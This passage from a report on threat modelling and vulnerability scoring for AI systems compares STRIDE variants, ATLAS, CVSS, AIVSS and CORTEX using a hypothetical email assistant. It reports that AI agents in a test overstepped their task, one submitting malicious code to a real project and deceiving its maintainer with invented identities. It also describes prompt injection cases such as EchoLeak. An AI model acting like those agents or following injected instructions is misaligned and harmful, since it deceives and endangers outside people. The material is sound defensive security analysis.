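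The assessor has to make most of the connections between ATT&CK and ATLAS by hand. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) examined 333 ATT&CK techniques that matter to hospitals and found that MITRE had published explicit links to ATLAS for 33 of them. For the other 300, the study had to infer a match and could do so only at the level of tactics.

Both catalogues also depend to some extent on what is already known. ATLAS draws on real attacks and on demonstrations by security teams (MITRE, 2023), so somebody must think of an attack before it can be included. Beyer adds that ATT&CK describes how known attackers behave against systems already in use. The email firm can't use it to find out which of its records matter most or which of its assumptions are wrong.

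### Three AI-aware methods on one system

Several researchers have adapted threat modelling to AI, but few have tried the results on a working system. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) did so in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, with the help of a small company whose software resembles the email firm's. The software reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and produces customised market reports, using language models hosted on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

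The researchers began with a literature search in June 2025, which returned 337 papers. They kept those that described a method based on a system's architecture, considered threats relevant to generative AI, were in English and came from an established venue. Screening titles and abstracts left 137 papers, and reading the full texts left eight. The researchers chose three methods designed for generative AI from these eight papers, relaxing their requirement for a case study to get three.

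The AI-as-a-Service framework (AIaaS) sorts a system's assets into groups such as data and model, and lists STRIDE-based threats for each. ADMIn ("Attacks on Dataset, Model and Input") starts from the three places an attacker might strike. ThreatFinderAI adds symbols for prompts and trained models to the diagram, and its software takes possible threats from ATLAS and other collections.

The company's diagram had 10 processes, seven data stores, 27 data flows and two external entities. The researchers analysed only the four processes that involve generative AI and the flows in and out of them. They compared the threats each method found with the Top 10 for language-model applications from OWASP, a foundation that publishes security guidance.

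| OWASP category | What goes wrong | AIaaS | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Input overrides the model's instructions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | The model reveals private or technical data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply chain | A supplier's model, data or software is unsafe | No | No | No |
| Data and model poisoning | An attacker corrupts the data or the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
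| Improper output handling | Other software acts on the model's output unchecked | No | No | No |
| Excessive agency | The AI has more access or freedom than its task needs | No | No | No |
| System prompt leakage | The model reveals its standing instructions | No | No | No |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | An attacker exploits the index used for document search | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
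| Misinformation | People rely on false output | No | No | No |
| Unbounded consumption | Heavy use exhausts money or computing power | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Even the two best methods covered only four of the nine applicable categories. Two of the missed categories apply directly to the email firm. Excessive agency applies because the assistant's account can read every customer's record to answer one customer's question. The supply chain category would include a malicious release of the gateway. If the results held for this firm, an assessor using any of the three methods would probably miss both threats.

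Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues trace the supply chain gap to the methods, none of which had a symbol for third-party libraries or container images, or a list of associated threats. They suggest generating diagrams automatically from source code and software bills of materials, so that nobody has to remember to include suppliers. They examined only the AI processes, which may have made the gap look wider, because a compromised supplier often does its damage elsewhere in a system.

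Seven members of the company's development team then read a summary of the methods and their results, and rated each method on seven dimensions. ThreatFinderAI came first on all seven, including the effort of regular use, probably because it was the only one with its own software. All three methods scored lowest on finding threats that arise from how people use the system. One developer called prompt injection "a real eye-opener", and another said the team would adopt a method more readily if it came with templates, a short training session and a link to their list of outstanding tasks.

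The study covers one system at one company, and its researchers call it exploratory. The methods work at different levels of detail, and the researchers had to judge which of the threats they identified matched which OWASP category, leaving a category blank if the match was unclear. The developers rated the methods from a report without using them. No one ran plain STRIDE on the same diagram, so the study can't show how much the AI-aware methods add to it. In a stronger test, several teams would analyze the same system, some with ordinary STRIDE and some with an adapted version, and the researchers would compare what they missed.

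### How STRIDE-AI, ASTRIDE and TRACE change the method

Newer proposals change different parts of the process. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) keeps STRIDE's six threat categories and defines each for AI. (Mauri and Damiani used the same name for a different method in 2021.) Spoofing becomes impersonating a model, as when a website offers free access to a well-known model and records what people type. Tampering becomes poisoning, and repudiation becomes the loss of records needed to trace an output to its source. Information disclosure means recovering training data by querying the model, denial of service means exhausting its computing power, and elevation of privilege means getting past its safety training.

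The translation makes STRIDE easier to apply to a model, but an assessor who used only the new meanings could miss other threats. Tampering with the gateway package isn't poisoning, for example, and an attacker who reads the customer database directly doesn't need to query the model. The email firm would have to apply both the original meanings and the new ones.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested their framework on a chatbot that they built with the small open model Llama-3-8b. The chatbot answered questions about a fictional company and read customers' emails. In their analysis, they identified the emails as a likely route for prompt injection. They then tried 50 hostile prompts three times each, and 80% of the attempts succeeded. After they stripped formatting from retrieved documents and put markers around the text of each email, the rate fell to 15%. This is useful evidence for the two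 defences, at least against prompts written before the defences existed. It is much weaker evidence for the framework, since an assessor using the OWASP list, which ranks prompt injection first, would also have examined the emails.

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh category, A, for attacks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection, corrupting an agent's memory and misusing its tools. It also automates threat identification by having several models that can read images examine a diagram and propose threats, which a language model then reconciles. Bandara, Hass and colleagues trained the image-reading models on about 1,200 computer-generated examples. In the sample answers they published, one model spotted only prompt injection before training, but afterward it also reported a poisoned context and unsafe use of tools.

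Bandara and colleagues conclude that ASTRIDE significantly improves accuracy, but they give no figures for how many threats it found, missed or wrongly reported. Their training curves show signs of overfitting, meaning that the models may have learned the examples too closely to work well on new diagrams. ASTRIDE's extra category is a sensible reminder that firms can use by hand, but the automation needs a proper test before anyone relies on it.

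Beyer proposes TRACE, which changes what the assessor records before applying STRIDE. The name stands for threat actors, roles, assets, critical invariants and edges. An invariant is something that must stay true, such as "no reply contains a record belonging to anyone but the sender". An edge is any place where data, control or trust passes from one party to another, including a supplier's update arriving on the firm's machines. At every edge, the assessor asks what would happen if the source were already compromised. STRIDE is the fourth of seven steps, and attack trees follow for the worst threats.

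Beyer's most useful distinction is between authorisation and authority. Authorisation is a check on whether an account may perform an action. Authority is everything the holder of a role could cause while passing every check. The email assistant is authorised to read each record it reads, so a search for broken permissions would find nothing wrong. Asking what the assistant could cause would show that the whole database is at risk.

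TRACE also has a step for considering combinations of people whom a system treats as independent. In October 2026, LiteLLM's release rule required approval from two engineers, and an attacker who had stolen both their tokens satisfied it alone. An assessor following TRACE would have had a reason to ask whether one break-in could yield both approvals.

Beyer developed TRACE at Oak Security, and the evidence for it comes from the firm's work, mostly with clients in cryptocurrency and related fields. He acknowledges that no controlled study has tested it, that it takes more work than a quick pass with STRIDE, and that two analysts might rank the same threats differently. He gives TRACE full marks on every graded dimension in his comparison of methods, but he chose those dimensions to highlight the problems TRACE addresses. Its questions are still worth borrowing because they cover supply chain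 threats and excessive agency, which all three methods missed in Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues' study.

### An agent as the source of a threat

Assessors normally list AI agents in a threat model as assets or processes for the firm to protect from attackers. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, shows why assessors should also list agents as possible attackers.

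In July 2026 the institute ran a cybersecurity challenge for AI agents 122 times inside a simulated network, using seven models. According to the institute's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

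Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and it was trying to complete its task. The institute had made unusual behaviour more likely by deliberately allowing internet access and switching off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task, but agents also overstepped in some runs with sound instructions. The institute doesn't yet know how far the agent believed it was acting in a fictional scenario, and it can't estimate how often an agent would behave this way in ordinary use.

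The incident is weak evidence of how often such incidents happen, but much stronger evidence of where to look for threats. The institute knew about the agents, the machines they ran on and their internet connection, and it had isolated those machines from the rest of its systems. The danger was to people outside the institute. To the open-source project, the agent was an outside attacker attempting an ordinary supply chain attack. An assessor going through a diagram with STRIDE mostly asks what an attacker might do to each process. For an agent, the assessor also has to ask what it might do to others with the access it has.

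The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. The email firm could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. If its assessor lists the assistant as a threat source, they can ask what the assistant could do with each permission, such as access to an account or the ability to send email, if it pursued its instructions in a way nobody intended, even with no criminal involved.

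### Would better catalogues close the gap?

Defenders of the existing methods can argue that assessors only need fuller lists of threats. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues' results support this argument. The AIaaS method, which had no entry for prompt injection, missed it in all four processes, while the two methods that had one found it in all four. The lists are also growing fast. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report that a project with 16 companies helped add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, with new coverage of agents. ATLAS now has monthly releases, and users can filter its entries to separate mature threats from emerging ones.

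Existing categories also work well for attacks that criminals carry out using AI. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity over the year to March 2026. It matched 13,873 observed actions to ATT&CK, and every one fitted an existing category. This perfect fit is less surprising because the study selected accounts with enough detail to map, but it does suggest that AI had mostly changed who could use familiar techniques and how quickly.

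ATT&CK did not capture the way attackers combined techniques. The account with the highest risk score belonged to a group behind a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. It used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. Its operators had built software that let an AI agent carry out an attack stage by stage and decide what to do next, and ATT&CK had no entry for that. MITRE's October release has since added techniques that involve AI, which may have filled part of this gap.

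People who compare the catalogues often have their own framework to promote, so their comparisons need careful reading. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade et al., 2025) rates ATLAS, a NIST taxonomy, OWASP's lists and a group of industry frameworks against Cisco's own on seven dimensions. Cisco's gets "Yes" on all seven, and no other framework gets more than one. Cisco chose the dimensions, awarded the ratings and sells AI security products, so the table is best read as a vendor's case for its own framework. ATLAS's "No" for covering multiple agents and their tools is also out of date, because by October 2026 ATLAS had techniques for poisoning an agent's tools and corrupting its memory. Cisco's taxonomy may still be a useful source of ideas, with 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques that extend to suppliers and to messages between agents.

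*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. The best, from OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, reached 65.3%, and five threats appeared in none of the frameworks. But a generative AI model drafted the threats, with instructions to explain how each one differed from risks already documented for single models, including in NIST's publications. Frameworks written around those documented risks were therefore likely to score badly. The study is more useful as a list of threats to check than as a measure of how much the frameworks miss.

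Longer lists are also harder to use. The developers in Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues' survey wanted short checklists, and an assessor with a few days to spare won't check every arrow on a diagram against several hundred techniques. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a review of 66 studies, concludes that listing threats must be combined with systematic testing.

In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) studied threats to automated shopping under a Google protocol that lets AI agents make payments with a customer's signed permission. They divided a purchase into five phases, identified five ways of setting up the system and listed 48 threats, some of which arise only in certain set-ups. They then built a test version and demonstrated attacks covering the eight threats they had rated high. An attacker who manipulated what the agent read beforehand could get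 a valid signature on a purchase the customer never intended.

A general catalogue could have suggested prompt injection to Aviv and colleagues, but they had to study the protocol to see that its signatures left the earlier steps unprotected. A catalogue is also not enough to identify supplier threats. The three methods that missed supply chain compromise could have taken it from ATT&CK, but their diagrams had no place for it. Threat graphs, which join separate weaknesses into routes, are one attempt to supply the missing connections. An assessor at LiteLLM could have found most steps of the March attack in ATT&CK, but would have had to check the company's own build settings to learn that a security scanner could read the credentials for publishing releases.

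## Scoring vulnerabilities

Once the assessor knows what an attacker might try, they look for the weaknesses that would let an attack succeed and judge how serious each one is. For ordinary software, other people have often done much of this work by describing each flaw in a public catalogue and scoring its severity out of ten. Many firms repair the highest-scoring flaws first. The email firm's assessor can look up the gateway package in the catalogue. Nobody else uses the assistant, so the assessor would have to score its flaws using the published formula.

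### CVE records

A Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) record is a public entry describing one vulnerability. Its number lets suppliers, customers and scanning tools refer to the same flaw. A CVE Numbering Authority, often the product's maker, assigns the number and writes the entry. The entry normally names the product and affected versions, briefly describes the flaw and links to the supplier's advice.

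One record, CVE-2025-32711, covers an attack close to the one the email firm fears. The flaw, nicknamed EchoLeak, was in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search its user's emails and documents. According to a post collected in Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711*, security researchers at Aim Labs found that a malicious email could sit unopened until the user asked Copilot a routine question. The software then retrieved the email and added it, including the attacker's instructions, to the model's input.

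The CVE format can record the Copilot flaw, but it is a poor fit. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces Microsoft's entry, which has a dash in place of a version number. Copilot runs on Microsoft's machines, so customers have no copy to check or update. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists the flaw under CWE-74, a broad weakness class that also covers injection attacks on ordinary programs.

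Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3, while Intruder lists a score of 7.5, which probably came from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both scores use the same formula.

### How CVSS turns ratings into a number

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) maintains the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. In version 3.1, an analyst rates a flaw on eight metrics. Four describe how easy the attack is, and three describe the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The eighth, scope, records whether the harm reaches a component under separate access control.

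Each rating stands for a fixed number. The email assistant's ratings for prompt injection would be as follows.

| Point | Rating | Reason | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | Anyone on the internet can send an email | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity | Low | The attacker can expect the email to work repeatedly | 0.77 |
| Privileges required | None | The sender needs no account | 0.85 |
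| User interaction | None | The assistant reads emails automatically | 0.85 |
| Confidentiality | High | The assistant can disclose every customer's record | 0.56 |
| Integrity | None | The account can only read records | 0 |
| Availability | None | The service keeps running | 0 |

FIRST's equations, which NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* reproduces, combine these numbers in three steps if the scope is unchanged:

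Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]

Base score = exploitability + impact, with a maximum of 10, rounded up to one decimal place

For the assistant, exploitability is 3.89 and impact is 3.60. Before rounding, they add up to 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5, in the "high" band (7.0 to 8.9). A flaw with no impact scores zero, however easy it is to exploit.

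If the harm reaches another component, impact becomes 7.52 × (B − 0.029) − 3.25 × (B − 0.02)¹⁵, where B is the part in square brackets above. The formula also multiplies the sum of impact and exploitability by 1.08. These changes raise the assistant's score to 8.6.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* treats a database that serves only one application as part of that application. The score is therefore 7.5 if only the assistant uses the customer database and 8.6 if the billing department's software uses it too, although the criminal steals the same records either way.

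The two scores for EchoLeak differ for a similar reason. The 7.5 uses the ratings in the table. Microsoft judged that the harm reached another component and added a low loss of integrity, which raised the score to 9.3 and moved it into the "critical" band. A firm that repairs critical flaws within a day and high ones within a month would have a different deadline for EchoLeak depending on which score it used.

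Nobody can settle such a disagreement by checking which score is true. NIST (2022) examined the accuracy of the CVSS base equations and noted that no independent measure of severity was available to calibrate them. The equations represent the opinion of the experts who maintain CVSS. This limitation affects ordinary software as much as AI.

The base score also describes a flaw in general, under worst-case assumptions, so FIRST advises customers to adjust it for their own circumstances. For example, if the email firm restricts the assistant's account to the sender's own record, the assessor can change the confidentiality rating to low, which cuts the score from 7.5 to 5.3. FIRST excludes financial losses from CVSS, and each score covers a single flaw, without the others an attacker might combine with it.

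### An attack that works 2% of the time

Language models often give different answers to the same text, so a prompt injection may work on one attempt and fail on the next. CVSS 3.1 rates attack complexity as low if the attacker can expect "repeatable success", and high if the attacker can't succeed at will and must put in some effort first. A malicious email that works 2% of the time fits neither definition well. Rating the complexity as high would lower the assistant's score from 7.5 to 5.9, which is in the medium band.

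That lower score could mislead the firm, because emails cost almost nothing to send. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, a criminal has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and about an 87% chance in a hundred (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

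The attempts may not be independent. If the firm has set the model to give the same reply to the same input, sending a hundred identical emails is no better than sending one. The firm might also notice the first few and block the rest. A criminal who rewrites the email after each failure could do better than the formula predicts. The assessor therefore needs to know how often a single attempt works and how many attempts a criminal could make before somebody intervened.

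In Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz's chatbot test, two defences cut the success rate of prompt injection from 80% to 15%. By the same calculation, an attacker with ten independent attempts at 15% would have an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. The defences would still be worth having, especially with a limit on attempts, but the base score would reflect neither the improvement nor its limits.

### What version 4.0 changes

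FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) comes closer to describing such attacks. It splits the old attack complexity rating in two. Attack complexity now covers defences that the attacker must get round, while a new rating, attack requirements, covers conditions that arise from the way the system runs. FIRST's example of such a condition is a race condition, in which an attack works only if two operations happen in a particular order, so the attacker may have to launch it several times.

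An assessor could argue that the randomness in a model's replies is also a condition of this kind, but another might disagree because FIRST does not mention language models there. The rating also has only two values, "none" and "present", so it would not distinguish a 2% success rate from a 50% one.

CVSS 4.0 describes the user's role in EchoLeak better than version 3.1, which records only whether someone other than the attacker must take part. Both published scores were calculated as if nobody else had to, although the user had to ask Copilot something. Counting that request as user interaction would have reduced the 7.5 score to 6.5. Version 4.0 adds a middle option, passive interaction, for users who trigger an attack without knowingly doing anything unusual.

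It also replaces scope with separate harm ratings for the vulnerable system and for other systems. The email firm's assessor could record a small loss in the assistant and a large one in the billing software, but would still have to decide where one system ends, because FIRST again counts a database that serves a single system as part of that system.

The equations are also gone. FIRST's user guide (2023) explains that its experts compared 270 sets of ratings, which together cover about 15 million possible combinations. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, describes the result as six groups of ratings that lead to an entry in a lookup table. The scores still rest on expert opinion, as in version 3.1.

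Version 4.0 also adds labels to the scores. "CVSS-B" marks a score based only on the base ratings, while "CVSS-BTE" marks one that also includes information about current threats and the firm's own environment. Without this information, the calculation uses worst-case values. New supplemental ratings, such as one for danger to people, do not alter the score.

### Four scoring systems and 56 attacks

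Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, tested how well existing scores distinguish attacks on language models. They collected 56 attacks, eight of each of seven types. Two types were jailbreaks, which get past a model's safety training either with the ability to see the model's internals (white-box) or without it (black-box). The others were prompt injection, evading filters, copying a model, working out what was in its training data, and poisoning.

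They scored every attack with four systems. The results for the eight white-box jailbreaks show how the systems differ.

| System | What it produces | Results for the eight jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| DREAD | An average of five ratings out of ten, such as damage and ease of discovery | 5.8 to 7.8 |
| CVSS | A base score out of ten | 6.9 to 8.5 |
| OWASP Risk Rating | A level based on likelihood and impact | Four high, four medium |
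| SSVC | A decision on how urgently to act | Six "immediate", two "scheduled" |

Mansour Bahar and Wazan used two statistics to measure how much the ratings differed. For DREAD and the OWASP system, they calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The DREAD damage ratings for the eight jailbreaks ranged only from 6 to 8, with a mean of about 7.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.7, so the coefficient was roughly 10%.

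For CVSS and SSVC, whose ratings are categories, the researchers used entropy to measure how much the ratings varied. Entropy is zero when every attack receives the same rating and rises as the ratings spread more evenly. All eight jailbreaks had the same rating for attack vector, so its entropy was zero. Attack complexity was high for five and low for three, which gives an entropy of 0.95 bits, close to the maximum of 1 for a rating with two values.

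Mansour Bahar and Wazan found that scores varied little overall between attacks. They concluded that many existing ratings are poorly suited to attacks on language models, particularly ratings with a few fixed values, as in CVSS, and called for more flexible ratings. Their result would matter to the email firm, because scores that barely differ between attacks are little help in deciding what to fix first.

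However, low variation alone does not prove that a scoring system is inadequate. The eight white-box jailbreaks may be about equally serious, and identical ratings for attack vector are correct if every attacker works over a network. The study also has no comparison group of ordinary software flaws. FIRST's *CVSS-SIG Version 2 History*, an early history of CVSS, records the designers' complaint that scores for ordinary vulnerabilities also lacked diversity and tended to "group together in a few places". A stronger test would compare the scores with an independent measure of harm.

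The attacks also had no specified setting. A jailbreak of a chatbot that can only write text might embarrass its owner, while a similar attack on the email assistant could expose a database. This difference may well be the largest one, but ratings for an attack on an unspecified model cannot reflect it.

The scoring method is another weakness. Three AI systems (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity) rated the attacks, and the researchers averaged the results after reviewing the reasoning. Averaging tends to reduce variation, which they wanted to measure. Their review may have increased it again, because when GPT-4o gave the first two attacks identical OWASP ratings, they asked for distinct ones, and GPT-4o changed several by a point. The models also misapplied some terms. GPT-4o, for example, treated "discoverability" as a measure of how well researchers knew about an attack.

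As a check, Mansour Bahar and Wazan had the models rate nine known software flaws and compared the results with published ratings. They describe the models' ratings as closely aligned with the published ones, but the models matched every CVSS rating for seven of the nine flaws and every SSVC rating for only one. The flaws dated from 2014 to 2019, so the models may have seen the published CVSS ratings in training.

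Some of the arithmetic is also wrong. Applying FIRST's formula to the published ratings for the 16 jailbreaks gives a different score for four of them. For example, one white-box jailbreak has a score of 7.1, while three others with identical ratings have the correct score of 7.5. Two black-box jailbreaks should score 5.8 instead of 7.2. These errors do not affect the entropy figures, which are calculated from the ratings, but they are a good reason not to rank attacks by the published scores.

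Later work has put less effort into repeating this comparison than into describing AI weaknesses more carefully and designing new scores for them.

### Weaknesses that a patch only partly fixes

In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) at the US research organisation RAND look for vulnerabilities by examining the parts of a generative AI system instead of starting from a list of attacks. They work from the training data, through the splitting of text into units and the model's internal layers, to the user interfaces. They identify 31 classes of vulnerability. Most differ fundamentally from ordinary software flaws because they arise from how a model learns, not from mistakes in its code.

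Many of the 31 are only partly patchable, meaning an update can reduce the weakness but not remove it. Prompt injection is one example. A programmer can prevent a similar attack on a database by sending commands and customers' data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, and people use it because it can follow instructions written in ordinary language.

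CVE records suit flaws that someone can fix. Microsoft's entry for EchoLeak lists an official fix and no known attack code, which lowers the CVSS 3.1 score from 9.3 to 8.1. The lower score is reasonable for the attack route Aim Labs found, but the fix doesn't remove the model's tendency to follow instructions in retrieved text. A firm that tracked only its open CVE records might think the danger had passed.

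Alhajjar and colleagues recommend treating such weaknesses as structural risks and managing them through system design, limits on use and continuous monitoring. For the email firm, this could mean keeping prompt injection on its list of risks permanently and restricting what the assistant's account can read. Conventional risk assessment can accommodate this, because assessors using NIST's SP 800-30 are already supposed to record lasting conditions that make harm more likely. Alhajjar and colleagues also acknowledge that some traditional computer systems have persistent architectural weaknesses.

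They judge that training data carries the greatest overall risk, because poisoned data can give a model a weakness that spreads to every service using that model. That ranking may be less useful to the email firm, which downloaded its base model and can't inspect the original data. The firm has more control over the points where outsiders' text enters the system, which they also highlight.

Two of their other recommendations would change scoring directly. They want security tests to account for chance in attacks on AI, for example by making many varied attempts. The email firm could then report the success rate, number of attempts and model version alongside the CVSS ratings. They also call for clear criteria on which AI weaknesses belong in existing catalogues. Without such criteria, one supplier might publish a CVE record for a successful prompt injection while another regarded it as normal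 model behaviour.

### NIST's cut to the National Vulnerability Database

Even a well-written CVE record may leave out information a firm needs. For years NIST filled such gaps in its National Vulnerability Database by adding a severity score and a standard list of affected products to each record, a process it calls enrichment. Scanning tools can use the product lists to match a new flaw to the software on a firm's machines.

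On April 15, 2026, NIST abandoned its goal of enriching every record. NIST (2026) attributed this to growth in submissions, which rose 263% between 2020 and 2025 and were nearly a third higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Its staff enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still could not clear a backlog that began in early 2024. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," NIST computer scientist Harold Booth said in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

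NIST now gives priority to records that meet certain criteria. Flaws in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities keep the priority they already had. Other records still appear in the database, but as "lowest priority", with no date for enrichment. NIST moved all backlogged records from before March 1, 2026, to a "not scheduled" category. It also no longer routinely adds its own score when the organisation that submitted the record has supplied one. Anyone can email NIST to ask for a record to be enriched, and it will review requests as resources allow.

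The notice doesn't discuss AI software, so its effect there must partly be inferred. It seems likely to disadvantage small open-source AI tools, because a package can be essential to the firms that use it without meeting NIST's criteria. Yang and colleagues found that many such tools were already missing from the lists that scanners use to recognise software. If a researcher reported a serious flaw in the email firm's gateway, the record might have no product list, and the firm's scanner might never flag it. Databases organised by package name, such as OSV, would offer some protection if the firm checked them.

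Losing the second score also makes disagreements harder to spot. Readers could see from EchoLeak's two scores that the scorers disagreed about how far the harm reached. If only the supplier's score appears, customers have to examine its ratings to notice that a different judgement was possible. The supplier gave EchoLeak the higher score, so there is no reason to assume that suppliers always play down their flaws. NIST also argues, fairly, that scoring the same flaw twice takes time it could spend on unscored ones.

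### The OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System

OWASP, whose Top 10 list covers threats to language-model applications, has proposed a score of its own. An early version, OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, took most of its base ratings from CVSS 3.1 and added nine specific to AI. Analysts scored details of the system from 0 (no known vulnerability) to 1 (severe), and the formula multiplied the nine results together:

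AI-specific score = robustness × data sensitivity × ethical implications × decision criticality × adaptability × attack surface × lifecycle weaknesses × governance × cloud threats × complexity multiplier

The last term ranged from 1.0 for a simple model to 1.5 for a very complex one.

Multiplying the nine ratings was a poor choice. If a system scored 0.5 on all of them, the product would be about 0.002, even though every rating indicated a moderate weakness. If it scored 1 on eight and 0 on the ninth, the product would be zero. The email firm's assistant could therefore have severe weaknesses in robustness and data protection and still get an AI-specific score of zero because its governance was excellent.

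On March 19, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) introduced a version that focuses instead on AI agents and treats their abilities as amplifiers of ordinary flaws. According to Spektion, a security company, version 0.8 combines the CVSS 4.0 base score, an agentic risk score, a threat multiplier and a factor for the defences in place. The agentic score draws on ten features of the agent that could make a flaw more harmful.

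AIVSS fits the email firm's problem more closely than CVSS does. Suppose two firms use the same flawed gateway, but only one lets its assistant read a customer database. The gateway would have the same CVSS base score at both firms, but its AIVSS scores should differ. An assessor could also distinguish between the firms by adjusting CVSS for their circumstances, so the main advantage of AIVSS is that it prompts the assessor to consider what the agent can do.

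OWASP warns that sums and products of its ratings have no exact meaning because the ratings are ordinal, which means that they put things in order without measuring the distance between them. A rating of 1 is worse than 0.5, but not necessarily twice as bad. The same objection applies to CVSS and to much other risk scoring.

The case for AIVSS rests largely on expert judgement. OWASP lists ten core risks for agents, ranked by severity as judged by experts, with tool misuse first and access control violations second. An appendix gives the results of a survey of contributors. FIRST developed CVSS in a similar way, but CVSS has been in use for far longer. To show that AIVSS improves on CVSS, researchers could have separate teams score the same agents with both systems, then compare how well the teams agreed and which scores better predicted the damage in realistic attacks.

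### CORTEX

In *CORTEX*, Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) depart further from CVSS by scoring AI failures of every kind, including security flaws, unfair decisions and regulatory breaches. They began with more than 1,200 recorded incidents, largely from the public AI Incident Database, and sorted the failures into 29 groups. They score each group in five stages.

1. The analyst multiplies likelihood by impact and applies an exponential function, so that a step near the top of the scale adds more than the same step near the bottom.
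2. Adjustments for context and governance reflect where the system operates and which rules apply to it, such as the EU's AI Act.
3. A technical adjustment covers matters such as exposure to attack and whether the model's performance is drifting.
4. Further adjustments account for the conditions of deployment and the risk that remains after controls.
5. Bayesian methods combine the evidence, and a Monte Carlo simulation repeats the calculation many times with varying inputs.

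The last stage addresses a weakness of single scores, which don't show uncertainty. If the email firm didn't know whether prompt injection worked 2% or 15% of the time, a simulation could draw a different rate on each run and show the range of possible results. That range would be only as reliable as the assumptions about those rates, so if the firm guessed them, the results would only reflect its guesses.

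The 29 groups are based on real incidents, but those incidents are weaker evidence for likelihood. A public database contains failures that somebody noticed and reported. It does not record how many similar systems ran without trouble, so an analyst cannot calculate a failure rate from it. Quiet thefts of data are also less likely to appear than embarrassing public mistakes.

The adjustments could also count the same fact more than once. If the email firm keeps poor records of what its assistant does, this might raise its governance score, its technical score and its remaining risk. Muhammad and colleagues designed each adjustment to be traceable, which would help an assessor notice the overlap. But a firm choosing a scoring system would benefit most from a record of later failures, showing whether systems with high CORTEX scores failed more often, or did more damage, than those with low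 ones.

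## Tracing attacks that cross from one layer to another

A severity score rates a single flaw, but a criminal who wants the email firm's customer records may have to exploit several. The assessor therefore needs a way to judge a whole sequence of steps, which may begin with a supplier and end in the firm's database.

### How separate ratings hide a sequence

In the attack path through the gateway package, a criminal steals the firm's cloud keys and uses them to open the customer database. The table shows how an assessor might rate each step alone, and how likely each step becomes once the earlier ones have succeeded. All the ratings and probabilities are invented.

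| Step | Likelihood, rated alone | Harm, rated alone | Probability once earlier steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm installs a malicious gateway | Moderate | Low: the firm rebuilds one machine | 0.5 |
| The criminal copies keys from that machine | Very low: outsiders can't run code there | Moderate: the firm replaces the keys | 0.4 |
| The criminal opens the database with the keys | Very low: only the firm has them | High: every customer record is at risk | 0.6 |

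Each entry on the list looks tolerable. The first step is fairly likely but does little harm by itself, and the last would be disastrous but seems to require keys that no outsider has. Neither rating is wrong, but the list doesn't show that the first step can lead to the last.

NIST allows an assessor to treat the whole sequence as one event, which makes it possible to assess likelihood and harm together again. The assessor then has to estimate how likely the sequence is.

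### Attack trees and attack graphs

An attack tree is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it branching out below. In the email firm's tree, the goal would be to obtain the customer records. Some branches are alternatives, any one of which is enough, while others are steps that must all succeed.

For steps that must all succeed, the assessor multiplies their probabilities, taking each one on the assumption that the earlier steps have succeeded:

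0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12

The gateway path therefore has a 12% chance of success over the assessment period. That is lower than the chance of any single step, so tracing a path does not always make a risk look worse. But the assessor has to use the probability of each step given that the earlier steps succeeded. If the second and third steps each had a 1% chance when rated alone, multiplying the standalone figures would give 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 20,000.

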